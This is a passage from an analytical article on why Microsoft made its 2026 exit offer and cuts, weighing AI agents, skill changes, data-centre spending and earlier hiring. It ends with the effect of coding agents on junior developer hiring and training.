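| Microsoft hired too many people earlier | Cuts fall on the parts that grew fastest, then stop | Heavy cuts at Xbox, but headcount still 55% above 2019 |

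#### Fewer people

Microsoft could make much larger cuts if agents were already letting it do the same work with fewer people. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that Microsoft engineers who adopted command-line agents merged about 24% more pull requests. If, on a generous assumption, all 77,000 people in product development became 24% more productive and Microsoft wanted no more software than before, it would need only about 62,000 of them. That reduction of 15,000 is five times the number of people, across all kinds of jobs, that Microsoft expects to leave through the exit offer.

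Microsoft may be using the gain in merged changes to build more software, or that gain may produce a much smaller gain in finished products, as other studies of developers suggest. Either way, agents are not yet reducing its need for people on anything like that scale. The choice of teams also doesn't fit well with the explanation that agents are reducing this need. Product support and order processing are among the easiest jobs to hand to agents, but neither is on the reported lists of eligible teams. Human resources is, although much of its work is poorly suited to agents.

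Agents could still reduce the workforce less visibly, if managers don't replace people who leave. The first step would be for the remaining employees to absorb their colleagues' work, as some told the Times they expect to do. The case for treating the Cowork team as a model would depend heavily on whether they did this by using agents or by working longer hours, and headcount alone can't show which.

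#### Different people

The spokesperson told John that Microsoft wants "the right talent in the right places". This explanation fits the July layoffs fairly well. The cuts were mostly in the commercial business and Xbox, and Coleman linked the commercial cuts to Microsoft's plan to place engineers alongside customers. In the year before the layoffs, Microsoft also moved more than 4,000 people into new roles, which is more than it expects to lose through the exit offer.

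The exit offer is a poor way to change the mix of skills. Microsoft can choose which teams take part, but not who on those teams accepts. A systems engineer with rare skills can take the money as easily as someone whose skills the company no longer needs, and she will probably find another job sooner. The offer can select for attitude, however, because people who dislike the new way of working are more likely to volunteer. The spokesperson also spoke of wanting "engaged talent" that helps Microsoft move quickly.

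#### More equipment

Microsoft spent $115.9 billion on property and equipment in the year to June 2026, up from $64.6 billion the year before. That is about $520,000 per employee, up from $283,000. Hood has said spending will exceed $50 billion in the current quarter. Kim (2026), who writes for the newsletter Tech Brew, argued in April that a company spending this much has to look for savings elsewhere, and warned that more drastic cuts could follow if the investment doesn't pay off. The investment bank KeyBanc, whose report Millward cites, also attributed the exit offer to an effort to protect profit margins.

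At the $150 an hour used earlier for an experienced developer, a year's work costs $288,000. At that rate, 3,000 departures would save about $860 million a year, which is as much as Microsoft spent on property and equipment every three days last year.

That comparison is a little unfair, because companies spread the cost of equipment over the years they expect to use it, and profits fall by this yearly charge, called depreciation. If we assume last year's purchases will last six years on average, they will add about $19 billion a year to Microsoft's costs. The savings from the exit offer would cover less than 5% of that. To cover all of it, Microsoft would have to eliminate 67,000 jobs at the same cost per person.

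Microsoft can also afford both its staff and its data centres for now, having earned $35.8 billion in the three months to June, so the exit offer can't literally be paying for the data centres. More plausibly, executives facing rising depreciation have told every department to watch its costs, and the exit offer is one of several results. Unusually small pay rises would also fit this explanation.

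Much of the new equipment is also for customers, who rent it through Azure or use it when they ask Copilot a question. When Microsoft buys a server to run another company's agents, it needs more capital but doesn't replace any of its own employees. Revenue per employee, which KeyBanc put at $1.5 million last year, can rise because staff have better tools, but also because the company rents out more machines.

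#### Earlier hiring

Joseph Phillips, an economist at Seattle University, told John that any discussion of the offer should start with Microsoft's recent growth. The company had about 144,000 employees in 2019 and 228,000 in 2024, an increase of 58%. It has announced about 20,000 layoffs since then, but its headcount is nearly as high as in 2024. "They have been hiring while they have been laying people off," he said. He doesn't see the exit offer as a plan for major downsizing, and repeated that view to Arshad in December.

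Phillips's figures are good evidence that Microsoft is not shrinking quickly, but weaker evidence that it is correcting a hiring mistake. Some of the growth came from acquisitions, notably the games company Activision Blizzard in 2023, which may help explain why Xbox has lost so many jobs. But Microsoft's revenue roughly doubled over the same five years, so a much larger workforce was not obviously a mistake. If the company thinks it was, it has so far reversed only about 5,000 of the 84,000 jobs it added.

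John reports that outside economists largely agreed with Microsoft that the offer was not mainly meant to cut headcount. Some also saw it as part of a broader move among large technology companies towards fewer workers and more equipment. Other companies have linked job cuts to AI more openly than Microsoft has. Kim notes that Meta cited the cost of its AI investments when it announced about 8,000 job cuts in April. In February the payments company Block cut about 4,000 jobs, some 40% of its staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, blamed AI.

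#### Telling the explanations apart

A change in the skills Microsoft wants, under pressure to control costs, best explains its actions in 2026. It accounts for the transfers, the stable headcount and the exclusion of the sales organisation, none of which would follow if agents were simply replacing people. Earlier growth probably explains part of the cuts at Xbox. Agents contribute by changing which skills Microsoft wants, which is close to what Nadella says. However, Microsoft could have reached the same conclusion without the Cowork team, because a company building data centres this quickly needs more infrastructure engineers regardless of how its software teams work.

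Evidence from 2027 could change this judgement. If Microsoft fills most of the vacated jobs with people who have different skills, the headcount in its next annual report should be close to 223,000. If the number of people in product development falls well below 77,000 while the company releases as much software as before, agents will seem a much more important cause. If AI revenue catches up with depreciation, Microsoft should make fewer cuts purely to save money.

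### Hiring and training junior developers

A company can also change its workforce by hiring fewer beginners, which attracts less attention than a layoff. Constantin reported that Orosz raised the slowdown in junior hiring with Nadella. Nadella wants to open the software engineers' mentoring programme to sales and support staff, which suggests that he expects Microsoft to keep training beginners and sees the slowdown as a transition rather than the end of entry-level jobs.

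The worry is that agents are best at the work beginners used to learn from. Maintainers of the .NET runtime mostly gave their coding agent small, well-defined tasks, such as cleanup and simple bug fixes. A newcomer who spends two days on a bug like that also learns how the code works and what reviewers object to. If an agent fixes it in an hour, the team saves time, but the newcomer doesn't learn those things.

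Employment of young software developers has fallen in the United States, although the cause is less certain. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses records from ADP, the country's largest payroll company. By July 2025, employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people that age fell 13% relative to less exposed occupations, after adjusting for changes that affected all of an employer's staff. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew.

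AI is unlikely to explain all of this. The decline began around the end of 2022, when AI could do little more than complete short pieces of code. Interest rates had just risen sharply, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The economists' method removes the effect of such shocks only if they affect an employer's junior and senior staff equally. But companies that need to save money often stop hiring graduates first, because that is easier than dismissing people.

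More recent figures support the same conclusion, but less strongly. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations. But they found that people aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely to start a job in one of those occupations than in 2022, a result that was barely statistically significant. Most of these data predate companies' use of software factories, so they are weak evidence of how many beginners a team like Cowork's would hire.

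If the slowdown lasted, it would eventually hurt teams like Cowork's, whose engineers need experience to write specifications, set boundaries and judge risky changes. If 5% of a company's experienced developers leave each year and a beginner needs three years to replace one, the company needs about 15 people in training at any time for every 100 experienced developers. A team of eleven would need one or two.

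Scott Hanselman, who works on Microsoft's relations with software developers, has proposed training new developers with the preceptor model from nursing. Stiefel interviews him about it in *How Will We Train Developers If AI Does the Routine Work*. A newly qualified nurse treats real patients beside an experienced colleague, the preceptor, who at first makes most of the decisions and gradually hands them over. In a software factory, a beginner might write the specification for the change that keeps Cowork from proposing meetings at lunchtime, direct the agents, and decide whether the result is safe to release. The preceptor would then ask why she accepted it and show her the line of code that opened access to colleagues' calendars.

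This would teach people judgement directly, instead of leaving them to pick it up while writing routine code. But if two of the eleven Cowork developers each spent a fifth of their time as preceptors, the team would lose two working days a week. The developers already have little time for judgement, because each of them directs so many agents.

Some companies may hire experienced engineers from competitors instead of training beginners. This can work for one company but not for the whole industry, and an employer that trains beginners risks losing them to a rival that doesn't. Microsoft can bear that risk better than most. It employs tens of thousands of developers, so it still benefits when someone trains on one team and then moves to another.
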